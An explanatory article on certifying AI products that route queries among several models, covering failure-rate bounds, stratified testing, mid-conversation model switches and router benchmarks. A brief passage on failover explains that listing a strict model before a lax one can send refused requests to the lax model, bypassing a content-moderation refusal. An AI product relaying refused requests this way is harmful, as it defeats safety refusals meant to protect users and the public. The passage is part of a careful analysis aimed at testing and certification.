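# Certifying AI products that route each query to one of several models

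## How routed AI products work and what it means to certify one

A routed AI product uses software called a router to choose which of several models answers each query or each turn of a conversation. The models the router can choose from, each at a stated version, form the pool. Users often don't know that a product has a router. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people thought it was a single model, as Fortune (2025) reported, although it consisted of several.

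Companies build products this way mostly to save money. A large model wastes computing power on easy questions and a small one gets hard questions wrong, so a product that sends each question to a suitable model can cost less and do about as well. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) write in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* that a well-designed router can even beat the best single model in its pool, because models are good at different things. But routing makes a product harder to certify, because testing the large model gives some information about only some of the answers users later get, and perhaps not about the ones that matter.

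### From query to answer

Microsoft sells a router as a standalone product to developers who build on its Foundry cloud service. As Microsoft describes it, the router reads the whole request, meaning the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the descriptions of any tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. It then estimates which model in the pool would do best and forwards the request to that model. The answer includes the chosen model's name in a field that the developer's software can read. Routing adds very little delay because the router is far smaller than the models it chooses among.

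How does a small program judge the difficulty of a question that it could not answer itself? Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe one method in detail. Their software turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and compares it with two stored sets of examples, one hard and one easy. It computes

δ = (similarity to the closest hard example) − (similarity to the closest easy example)

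and labels the query hard if δ is above a threshold θ, easy if δ is below −θ, and medium otherwise. Difficulty is one of eleven such signals. Others include the language, the length, the subject and the user's role, and the operator combines them with and/or rules, each of which carries its own list of permitted models. In the healthcare configuration that Liu and colleagues sketch, sensitive queries may go only to models on the hospital's own premises.

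That calculation happens before any model has answered the query. A cascade instead has a small model answer first, estimates whether the answer is good enough, and passes the query to a larger model if it isn't. Moslem and Kelleher find that working products often combine the two designs. In either design, each path through the product is called a route, which is one model together with the prompt, tools and settings it runs with.

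### What makes a router switch

Routers usually choose a model based on the difficulty of the query and the cost of answering it. *Brick* (2026) describes the router's job as knowing "which model is the cheapest among those that will succeed". Microsoft's router has three modes, which differ in how much predicted quality it gives up for a lower price. Suppose it predicts a score of 92 for the largest model on some prompt, 91 for a mid-sized model and 88 for a small one. In Quality mode, it picks the largest model whatever the cost. In Balanced mode, the default, it picks the cheapest model within roughly 1 to 2 percent of the best score, so it chooses the mid-sized one. Cost mode widens the range to 5 or 6 percent, so the router chooses the small model. Microsoft gives these percentages as illustrations.

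Other routers switch models when a message is potentially dangerous or sensitive. Anthropic runs classifiers, small models that detect requests in areas such as dangerous biology, on everything users send to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a flagged request may go to a less capable Opus model instead. OpenAI may switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI's routing applied message by message, while in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

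A usage limit can switch a user to another model, whatever the query contains. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort once they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

A product may also switch models when a provider is down, which is called failover. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* documents a typical version. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, and a developer can list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error, the request goes to the next. Outages and rate limits trigger this switch, but so do content-moderation refusals. So if a developer lists a strict model before a lax one, the product will send the lax model some of the requests the strict one refused, possibly without the developer intending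 it.

A fallback is a route that the product uses because its first choice is blocked, unavailable or over its limit. Fallbacks make the choice of model depend on more than the query. The same message can reach one model at nine in the morning and another at noon, after a quota runs out. A tester who sends every query from a new account when traffic is low may never reach the fallback.

Companies also move between these kinds of routing. By October 2026, OpenAI had stopped automatically raising the thinking level for complex requests when Plus and Pro subscribers chose the Instant setting, but it kept automatic switches for safety. GPT-6 Sol runs Instant and most of the higher levels, so switching between those levels changes the route but not the model. OpenAI made the same change for large organisations, except in workspaces with "specialized medical routing", according to its *ChatGPT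 Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. It still lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically for business customers.

### Routing is not mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts models are often confused with products that route queries among several models. A mixture-of-experts model is a single model whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. At each layer, the model activates only a few experts for each fragment of text, so the selection happens within one run of one network. For example, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 900 reading-comprehension items in each of 13 languages and recorded which experts it activated.

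The difference between a mixture-of-experts model and a routed product has practical consequences for certification. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model trains the experts and the mechanism that picks them together, tests them together and releases them under one version number, so any test of the model also tests how it picks experts. A routed product's models come from separate training runs, often at separate companies, and someone can replace one of them without changing the others.

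The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) applies "mixture-of-experts" to collections of independently trained models. *Brick* calls such collections "Mixture-of-Models" (MoM), an abbreviation that Liu and colleagues use for "Mixture-of-Modality". It is safer to classify a system by whether someone could replace one part without retraining the others than by its name. If someone could, the system is a routed product.

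### Selection, router change and pool change

At a hypothetical hospital, an assistant sorts the messages that patients send through the website as emergencies, as needing a reply the same day, or as routine. The assistant uses a large, slow, expensive model (A) and a small, cheap one (B). A router gives each message a difficulty score between 0 and 1 and sends it to A if the score is 0.5 or more, otherwise to B. If A is unavailable, all messages go to B. The failure the hospital fears most is the assistant marking an urgent message as routine.

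Two messages arrive on Monday. One asks to move an appointment to Thursday, scores 0.1 and goes to model B. The other mentions a tight chest since the morning, "probably the new inhaler", scores 0.6 and goes to model A. This is selection, the router's choice of a model for one query while the router and the pool stay unchanged. The product is the same as it was on Sunday, even though two different models have answered.

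On Tuesday the supplier raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to save money. Both models are unchanged and every test report on them is still accurate, but a message like the one about the tight chest now goes to B. This is a router change, meaning that the supplier retrains the router or gives it a new threshold or rule without changing the pool of models.

On Wednesday the supplier replaces B with a newer version. Every message takes the route it would have taken on Tuesday, but a different model now answers most of them. This is a pool change, which means that someone has added, removed, retrained or replaced a model.

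Let r be the router, q the query and s the state of the service, such as the quota left and the providers that are up. The product's answer is the output of model r(q, s) when given q. The design consists of r and the pool of models. Selection only computes r(q, s), which a tester can do in advance for as many queries and states as time allows. A router change replaces r, and a pool change alters the models that r selects from. After either change, earlier tests are evidence about a product that the hospital no longer runs, although they may still be good evidence about the new one if the change was small.

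Both kinds of change happen in commercial products. Anthropic made a router change on August 6, 2026, when it updated its biology classifier. The update reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a while two different routers operated under the same model name. OpenAI made a pool change in March 2026, when it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for subscribers who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

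Version labels are a poor guide to either. In December 2025 Microsoft said that each version of its router had a fixed set of models and that only a newer version could add new ones. It later dropped that promise for the current version, 2025-11-18, and now adds models to it "without changing the version identifier", while two older versions stay frozen. By November 2026 the product's catalogue page, *model-router*, listed 43 models under the 2025-11-18 label, including one dated October 26, 2026.

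InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) examined one such refresh, in which the pool gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and lost four older models. Customers on the default settings received the change automatically, but those who had restricted the router to a chosen subset of models did not. InfoQ quotes the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis, who observed that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." A customer's software can keep calling the product in the same way while the answers change in character. A new model can also affect requests that never reach it. The product reliably accepts only as much input as the smallest model in the pool can take, so adding one small model lowers the limit for every customer.

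Choosing a subset of models keeps the pool from changing, but it may not keep the router from changing. Microsoft adds features to the current version over time and says that the router recalibrates itself to whatever subset the customer picks, so a change to the pool also changes the router. Leaving the router unchanged creates a different problem, which Moslem and Kelleher call staleness. A router that learned the strengths of one set of models keeps relying on what it learned after the set has changed.

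Selecting a model and changing the router are hard to separate when the router keeps learning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a router, "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switch models by hand. Liu and colleagues express the idea as a formula in which the router's settings at each step equal the previous settings plus a small correction towards whatever has recently produced better answers, so each selection can affect later ones. An examiner could count every correction as a router change, but this is strict and might mean thousands of changes a year. Alternatively, the examiner could treat the learning rule as part of the design and examine it, together with limits on how far it may change the router. The second approach seems more workable, but the supplier would need to have set such limits and be able to show that they hold.

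### What it means to certify something

The terms "evaluated", "audited", "certified" and "approved" differ in who assesses an AI product and what happens when it falls short, but people use them almost interchangeably.

| | Who does it | What they examine | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, or outside testers with access | Behaviour on a chosen set of tasks | Nothing automatic; the developer may fix or delay the product |
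| Audit | A party independent of the developer | Systems, practices and claims, against a standard or the company's records | An adverse finding, on which the company, its customers or its insurers may act |
| Certification | An independent certification body | A named object, against specified requirements | No certificate, or the loss of one |
| Regulatory approval | A public authority | The product in the application, for a stated use | The maker may not lawfully sell it for that use |

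The word "audit" does not yet have a settled meaning in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a demanding definition for the most advanced developers, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information evaluate a company's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety claims. That access matters for a routed product because the router's rules and its records of which model answered are usually not public.

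The standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms used in certification, and Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces them in its glossary. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as third-party attestation "related to an object of conformity assessment". Attestation, according to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A note adds that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. The current edition of the standard, ISO (2020), introduced "object of conformity assessment" as a term, along with "expiry". IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, still uses the older wording, "products, processes, systems or persons".

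A certificate therefore needs a defined object. So do the other three, if less formally: an evaluation score applies to whatever the testers ran, an audit finding to the systems in its scope, and an approval to the device in the file. The object is obvious for a single model at a fixed version, but identifying it takes more thought for the hospital's assistant. A certificate for model A doesn't cover messages sent to B. One for A, B and the router together, at Monday's versions and threshold, covers every message but describes a product that changed on Tuesday. Microsoft advises sending "compliance-mandated" work to one fixed model instead of the router, which avoids the problem but gives up routing for that work.

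Under the ISO vocabulary, the object of certification need not be a fixed version of the software. Certifiers have long certified processes, and a certificate could in principle cover the supplier's procedure for changing thresholds and replacing models. That certificate would remain valid when the supplier made such changes, but the hospital would learn less from it about how the product will handle the next message from a patient with chest tightness.

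## How a routed product's failure rate depends on its models and its router

To work out how often its assistant fails, a hospital needs to know which messages the router sends to each model and how often each model fails on those messages. It can't work this out from each model's overall failure rate alone.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

For single messages, the product's failure rate is

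F = Σ w(m) × c(m)

where the sum runs over every model m in the pool. F is the probability that the product fails on a random query from the mix it meets in use. The weight w(m) is the share of queries that the router sends to model m, and the weights add up to 1. The other factor, c(m), is the conditional failure rate, meaning how often m fails on the queries the router sends it. The formula holds because exactly one model answers each query. The product's failures therefore split into one group per model, and the group for m makes up w(m) × c(m) of all queries.

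The sum predates routed AI products. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies it to the computers that shut down nuclear reactors, with types of plant incident in place of models. *LEC* (2025) presents a method for controlling errors when a system may pass a question to a second model or decline to answer. It calls a quantity closely related to c(m) the "selection-conditioned error rate".

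A developer's test report usually gives a different number, which we can write a(m): how often m fails on all the test queries. In the triage assistant, suppose that A fails on 1% of all messages and B on 4%, and that at Monday's threshold the router sends 10% of messages to B. Weighting the published rates by traffic gives

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

This would be correct if the router chose at random. But it sends B the messages that look easy, and some messages look easy only because they are short. "Feeling a bit off again" gives either model very little to go on. Suppose that B fails on 12% of the messages it receives and A on 0.8%. Then

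F = 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 12% = 0.72% + 1.2% = 1.92%

which is almost half as high again as the first estimate. Both published rates are still accurate, and together with the conditional rates they determine how each model would do on the other's messages:

| | Messages the router sends to A (90%) | Messages the router sends to B (10%) | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failure rate | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1% |
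| B's failure rate | 3.1% | 12% | 4% |

The test reports give the figures in the right-hand column, but the product's failures come from the 0.8% and the 12%. The 12% is invented, but routers do seem to struggle with hard queries, where the choice of model matters. The routers in *The Routing Plateau* (2026) picked a wrong model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard queries as on easy ones.

A would have failed on 2.8% of the messages sent to B, while B fails on 12% of them. Because B gets a tenth of all messages, the assistant's failure rate is 0.1 × (12% − 2.8%) = 0.92 percentage points higher than A's would be alone. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses this identity to judge safety routers. The extra harm from routing, compared with using one fixed model, is the share of requests sent to other models times the difference in harm on those requests.

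The same identity reduces the testing needed after a router change. When the supplier raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on Tuesday, only messages that score between those values change model, so only they can change the failure rate. If they make up 5% of traffic, and B fails on 6% of them where A failed on 2%, F rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points, to 2.12%. A tester can run both models on a sample of the messages that moved, without retesting the rest. Monday's tests of B help little, because B wasn't receiving those messages then.

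### The best and worst possible routers

A product can fail more often than its worst model, so B's 4% is not a ceiling. If A and B never fail on the same message, a product whose router always picked the wrong model would fail on 1% + 4% = 5% of messages. With a perfect router, it would fail on none, because at least one of the two models gets each message right.

To state this for any pool, let f(m, q) be 1 if model m fails on query q and 0 if it doesn't. Then every router satisfies

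E[min f(m, q)] ≤ F ≤ E[max f(m, q)]

where E is the average over queries, and the minimum and maximum run over the models in the pool. The minimum is 1 only if every model fails on q. The maximum is 1 as soon as any model does. With two models, everything depends on how much their failures overlap. If both fail on a share o of messages, the best router fails on o and the worst on 5% − o. So 4% is a real ceiling only when o is 1%, which means that B also fails on everything that defeats A.

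Separate test reports don't cover how much the models' failures overlap, so the safe ceiling on the product's failure rate is the sum of the models' rates. If each of the 43 models listed for Microsoft's router failed on 1% of queries, the ceiling would be 43%. Traffic shares can lower the ceiling, because a model can't fail on more queries than it receives. Each model adds at most the smaller of its traffic share w(m) and its failure rate a(m), so if B received only 2% of messages, the worst case would be 3% instead of 5%.

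A tester can measure the overlap in the models' errors by running every model on the same queries. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, did this with eight small models. On 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best single model was wrong on 39.3%, but all eight were wrong together on only 8.7%, which is the failure rate a perfect router would have had. A real router may not reach that figure, because it has to choose a model before any of them answers. Shihab and colleagues prove that the failure rate of the best router working from the prompt alone falls between those of the best single model and the perfect router.

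The minimum also becomes less informative as the pool grows. Bhatti and Vaddina looked at 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests. The safest model gave harmful output on 3.3% of them, but at least one model responded safely to each request, so a perfect router would have scored zero, which is unsurprising with so many models to choose from. Adding a model never raises the minimum or lowers the maximum, so the gap between the best and worst routers never narrows.

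Researchers mostly compute the minimum, since they want to know how much routing could gain. A certifier has more use for the maximum. If the rate at which at least one model fails is acceptable, then the product is acceptable under any router, and Tuesday's new threshold wouldn't matter. (Wednesday's replacement of B still would.)

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, show how to bound a whole system's failure rate from separate tests of its components, without assuming that the components fail independently. Their result covers the worst possible router if we treat the product as failing whenever any of its models does. If each model passes n tests, on random samples of all queries, with no failures, then at 95% confidence the worst router's failure rate is at most about 3/n, however many models there are. The bound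 doesn't grow with the number of models because each model's clean record adds evidence. For example, if two models each failed on 0.1% of queries, the chance that both would pass 3,000 tests is only about 0.05 × 0.05, compared with 0.05 for one model alone. The method requires n tests per model and allows no failures, so the triage models, which fail on 1% and 4% of queries, would almost certainly not pass.

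### How many tests each route needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. If p is 1 in 1,000, that takes n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives exact figures of 299 tests for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Testing on this scale is normal in the nuclear industry. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B power station was tested on 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

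Suppose the hospital samples 3,000 messages from its ordinary traffic and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The product's overall rate is then below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But a route with 1% of the traffic received only about 30 of those messages, and 30 clean tests give an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The two results don't conflict, because a route that gets 1% of the traffic and fails on 9.5% of it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the total failure rate. But those failures matter a good deal to the people on that route. Routers can use the language of a message as a signal, so the 1% might be everyone who writes to the hospital in Portuguese, and the test can't rule out that the assistant mishandles nearly one in ten of their messages.

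The overall bound also depends on the route's share of queries staying small. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests across five classes of incident. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of incidents, so it gets six tests, and the bound on the whole system is 0.1%. If that class grows to 10.2% of incidents, the bound rises to 4%, although the software has not changed and has shown no failures. By their approximate formula, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3 times the largest value of (share in use) / (number of tests), so a class with very few tests can determine the bound once its share grows. A fairly modest number of extra tests prevents most of this rise. With 300 more on the rare class, the bound after the same shift is only 0.22%, and with 300 more on every class it stays at 0.1%.

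A routed product's shares can change much faster than a power station's. When A goes down, the hospital's fallback sends every message to B, including those the router normally keeps away from it. Extra tests on B's usual messages wouldn't cover this, because the formula assumes that a class's failure rate stays the same as the class grows. It makes more sense to treat "A's messages, answered by B" as a separate route and test it, even if it carries no traffic on most days.

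The number of tests can also overstate the evidence. Testers often write prompts in families, as variations on a template, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 880 independent ones. Kaur also points out that a test with no failures on one mix of queries puts no limit on failures under another mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. All the failures could be on kinds of queries that the test rarely includes. In a routed product, queries sent down a rarely used route are an obvious example.

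### Testing each route separately

Stratified testing deals with small routes by taking a separate random sample from each route. The tester measures the failure rate in each sample, multiplies it by the route's share of real traffic and adds up the results. This is the same weighted sum as before, with measured rates in place of the true c(m).

A tester can find enough messages for a small route by sorting an archive with the router alone, which takes little compute. A route with 1% of traffic yields 3,000 messages from an archive of 300,000. The expensive steps, running the triage models and having clinicians check their answers, are necessary only for the messages in the sample.

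If the hospital has a budget of 3,000 tests for the triage assistant and samples messages in proportion to traffic, B gets 300 of them. At the assistant's failure rates, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is then about 1.9 percentage points for B's rate and 0.24 for the product's. Splitting the tests evenly between A and B reduces these to 0.8 and 0.22. The even split makes the estimate for B much more precise and the estimate for the product slightly more precise, because B causes over 60% of the failures with a tenth of the traffic.

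This method works even if the router judges difficulty poorly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a stratified estimate for AI answers grouped by the model's stated confidence, and notes that the confidence scores need not be accurate because they only sort the answers into groups. A router's difficulty scores need not be accurate for the same reason. If the router sends B messages that B handles badly, the failures will show up in a random sample of B's messages.

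But stratified testing assumes that the sample within each route is random, that the router and pool are the ones the hospital will run, and that the assumed shares are correct. If B's share were 20% when the hospital believed it was 10%, the true failure rate would be 3.04% instead of 1.92%, even with the conditional rates unchanged. Shares drift, so someone has to keep checking them after approval.

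Statistical testing also assumes that failures can be detected. This is easy to overlook because engineers in other fields satisfy it without much trouble. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, requires a statistical test to have an adequate way of detecting failures. At a nuclear plant, failures are easy to detect because the right response to nearly every simulated incident is to shut the reactor down. But whether a patient's message was urgent is a matter of clinical judgement, and if the product and the checker both miss an urgent message, it counts as a pass.

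With stratification, a certifier can certify every route instead of the average, but the number of tests required grows with the number of models. Showing that each of 43 models fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the queries it receives would take nearly 129,000 tests without a failure, before counting fallbacks or different prompts and settings for the same model. A certifier who can't run that many tests could accept looser bounds on routes that handle only low-stakes queries, but the router would then have to identify those queries reliably.

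### Conversations that switch models

The standard also requires test runs to be independent. A reactor's protection system meets this requirement by resetting after each shutdown, but a conversation doesn't reset between turns, and a routed product may change models partway through.

A conversation of T turns routed among K models can follow K^T different sequences of models. With ten turns, two models give 1,024 sequences and 43 models give about 2 × 10¹⁶. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing routers on conversations, describes running them all as intractable. Products that keep a conversation on the fallback model after a switch, as Anthropic's apps do, allow far fewer. With two models and at most one switch, always from the main model to the fallback, a ten-turn conversation has only 11 possible sequences.

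A tester can measure the overall failure rate however many sequences are possible. If a tester samples 3,000 whole conversations as the product runs them and finds no failures, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations fail, at 95% confidence. Each conversation counts as one trial, whatever its length. Kaur applies the same rule to experts who probe a model for weaknesses, counting a hundred probes that each build on the last as one trial.

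Testing each model separately is not enough to test a routed product. In a single-model test, the model continues a conversation in which it wrote all the earlier answers, but after a switch it has to continue from another model's answers. Whether it fails depends on this history as well as on the latest message. Xue and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns lowered the quality of the answer by at least three points out of ten on 58.7% of turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

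A product that switches models during a conversation can fail where either model alone would have succeeded. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant ask one question before it sorts a message. Model A usually asks before deciding, while model B never asks and marks any mention of a tight chest as urgent. A patient reports a tight chest, the router sends the message to A, and A asks whether it gets worse with exercise. The patient replies "a bit, on the stairs". The reply is short and has a low difficulty score, so the router sends it to B. B treats the chest complaint as already dealt with and the reply as a minor detail, and marks the conversation as routine. A alone would have marked it urgent on the second turn, and B alone on the first. The bounds from the best and worst routers don't cover this failure, because it appears in neither model's own test results. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore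 restrict their bound to routers that choose once, before a run begins, and treat a switch during the run as a separate quantity to estimate.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of every ordered pair of nine models, in which one model handled the early turns of a conversation and the other gave the final answer. The baseline was the second model handling the whole conversation. On a test in which instructions accumulate over three turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The effect depended on the order of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse after GPT-5-nano's turns than after its own, while GPT-5-nano did 9.6 points better after Haiku's. About a quarter of the 72 pairs showed a statistically significant change, compared with the about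 5% expected by chance.

In Khraishi and colleagues' other test, models answer a series of questions about a passage. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.774 on the last question when it had answered all the earlier ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.784. When Sonnet answered the earlier questions and DeepSeek the last, the score was 0.749, lower than for either model alone. The drop is small and comes from one pair out of many, but missing information can't explain it, because the model had the passage throughout. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes treats the earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them instead of rechecking the passage, much as B does in the hospital example.

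If handover effects were unique to each ordered pair of models, a pool of 43 models would need 1,806 handover tests. Fewer may be enough, because Khraishi and colleagues found that two numbers per model explained at least 70% of the variation between pairs. The first measures how a model's turns affect whichever model comes next, and the second measures how it copes with other models' turns. However, the second number correlated only weakly between their two tests (about 0.2), so a hospital probably couldn't use a value from someone else's benchmark.

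When a product switches models during a long task, its failure rate can differ substantially from that of the model that finishes the task. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had AI agents fix real software bugs and switched models partway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% of the tasks, and the stronger Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full record of Haiku's work, it solved 69.2%, so using Opus's own rate for those runs would understate the failure rate by ten percentage points. Deleting the record but keeping Haiku's code edits raised the success rate to 72.4%. When Haiku took over from Opus, deleting the record lowered the success rate. What the product passes from one model to the next is therefore part of the route, and changing it calls for new tests.

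A tester also cannot predict the outcome of a run that switches models partway by joining the first half of one model's log to the second half of another's. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tried to predict the outcomes of switched runs from the second model's own log on the same task. Nearly all runs failed, because the models were small, so predicting failure was usually right. But the prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success. In three of those cases, on two tasks, the switched run succeeded although each model had failed alone. Five cases are very few, and these three were unexpected successes rather than unexpected failures, but neither model's log contains these outcomes.

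Recorded conversations are still useful for testing the first answer after a switch. Khraishi and colleagues recommend giving real conversation histories to the model that might take over and checking its next answer. This works for one turn because the history is already fixed. After that, each user message depends on the new model's last answer, so the tester needs enough live conversations, with real or simulated users, for each common kind of switch. If 1% of conversations switch from A to B, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of these switches, and the bound on how often they fail is again about 9.5%.

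## How well routers choose, and how they are tested

A routed product's failure rate depends on which queries the router sends to which model, so a certifier needs to know how well routers choose. On queries that resemble their training data, the best routers do somewhat better than any single model. On unfamiliar kinds of queries, the routers in published tests have mostly done no better than a sensible fixed choice, and the usual way of testing routers doesn't reveal this.

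### How developers train and score a router

To train a router, a developer usually sends the same queries to every model in the pool and records how good each answer was and what it cost. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, automate this for a pool of 18 models. The result is a table with a row for each query and a column for each model. The quality entry can be a mark for a correct answer, a score from an AI judge or a label for harmful output. The router learns to predict these entries from the text of the query, and typically picks the model with the highest value of

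(predicted quality) − λ × (predicted cost)

where λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. Suppose the hospital's router predicts that model A will sort a message correctly with probability 0.99 and model B with probability 0.96, and that A costs $0.01 more. It then picks B whenever λ is above 3 per dollar. The formula treats an urgent message marked as routine the same as a routine message marked as urgent, unless the developer builds the difference into the quality score.

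Filling in the table is expensive, because every new model has to answer every query. Moslem and Kelleher describe a cheaper method that learns from a product's logs, where each query has an answer from only one model. The developer then has to correct for how the old router assigned queries to models.

To score a router, a tester takes queries that the developer kept out of training and looks up how well the model chosen for each query did. The tester then averages these results and compares the average with reference points. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three: a router that picks at random, the single model with the highest average accuracy ("Best Single"), and a perfect router that picks a model with a correct answer whenever there is one ("Oracle").

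### What router benchmarks show and leave out

LLMRouterBench is one of the largest public tests of routers. It contains 391,645 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Li and colleagues round the number of answers up to "over 400K". Twenty of the models are small and similar in size, and the other 13 are flagship models that differ widely in price.

On the small models, the leading routers scored about the same as each other, and close to what a rule would score by sending each dataset to the model that does best on it. The routers may have learned little more than how to tell mathematics from code. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the best routers were correct only about 24% of the time. On the flagship models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. OpenRouter's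 commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers couldn't change.

Other results are more favourable to routing. Feng and colleagues found that learned routers beat the strongest fixed model by 14.6% in relative terms, because small models answered many queries correctly that the largest one got wrong. Shihab and colleagues found that a perfect router would beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the task. However, the strongest router they tested achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain.

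None of LLMRouterBench's seven subject areas measures harm, which is its main gap for a certifier. The benchmark leaves out very long inputs, images and most specialist fields. Researchers also collect only one answer per model and query, a problem that *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) describes as common to the literature. Models answer with some randomness, so if the best model failed on a query and another succeeded, a second try might reverse the result.

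Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, point out that a product with a strong large model may score well even if its router chooses badly. They measure the router alone by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher difficulty score to a question the small model gets wrong than to one it gets right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect router scores 1. Four of the seven methods they compared averaged between 0.48 and 0.53, even on familiar kinds of question. Their own method did best, with 0.69 on familiar kinds and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones.

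### Testing a safety router on unfamiliar requests

Benchmarks usually split their queries at random into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same sources. Real users send kinds of query that the tests did not include, a difference researchers call distribution shift. To imitate it, they leave a whole dataset or subject out of training and test the router on that. In *SeLMRoute* (2026), every method was less accurate on questions from a dataset left out of training. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data, even when cost was ignored.

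Bhatti and Vaddina studied how shift affects safety routers, which pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They used the same 44 models and 393 harmful requests as their calculation for a perfect router. The requests come from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, and fall into seven categories, including copyright. Two AI judges had labelled every answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. For each model, they trained a simple predictor to estimate the risk of harm from the words of the request, and the router used these predictions to choose a model.

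They then compared the router with a single fixed model, which they chose in two ways. The honest baseline is the model that did the least harm on the training requests, so an operator could have picked it. The hindsight baseline is the model that did the least harm on the test requests, which nobody can know in advance. Li and colleagues' Best Single is a hindsight baseline.

With random splits, hindsight lowered the baseline's harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030, depending on the number of models in the pool. When Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole categories, hindsight lowered the rate by 0.045 to 0.113, or up to about 11 requests in every 100. The harm rates in the table are for held-out categories and come from a separate run, in which the smallest difference was 0.043.

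| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In every row, the router does worse than the hindsight baseline and better than the honest one. Its answers are the same in both comparisons, so whether routing seems to help depends only on the choice of baseline. The 0% arises because Bhatti and Vaddina picked a new hindsight model for each fifth of the data, and at least one of the 44 models always had no failures on so few requests. When they picked one hindsight model for all the data, the difference with held-out categories was still 2.2 to 8.4 percentage points.

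The router's small wins over the honest baseline came almost entirely from choosing a different fixed model, not from matching models to requests. It gave each model the score

t × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − t) × (average predicted harm)

and served the model with the lowest score. At t = 1 it relies on the request alone, and at t = 0 it ignores the request and always serves the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data set t, which nearly always came out as 0 when they held out categories. In 82% to 91% of trials, the router served every unfamiliar request with the very model that the honest baseline would have used.

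This is probably because the wording of a request predicts harm much less well when the category is new. The predictors' average AUROC fell from 0.86 with random splits to 0.65 with held-out categories. A router trained on copyright requests can learn which models mishandle them, but without that training, each model's overall record is a better guide.

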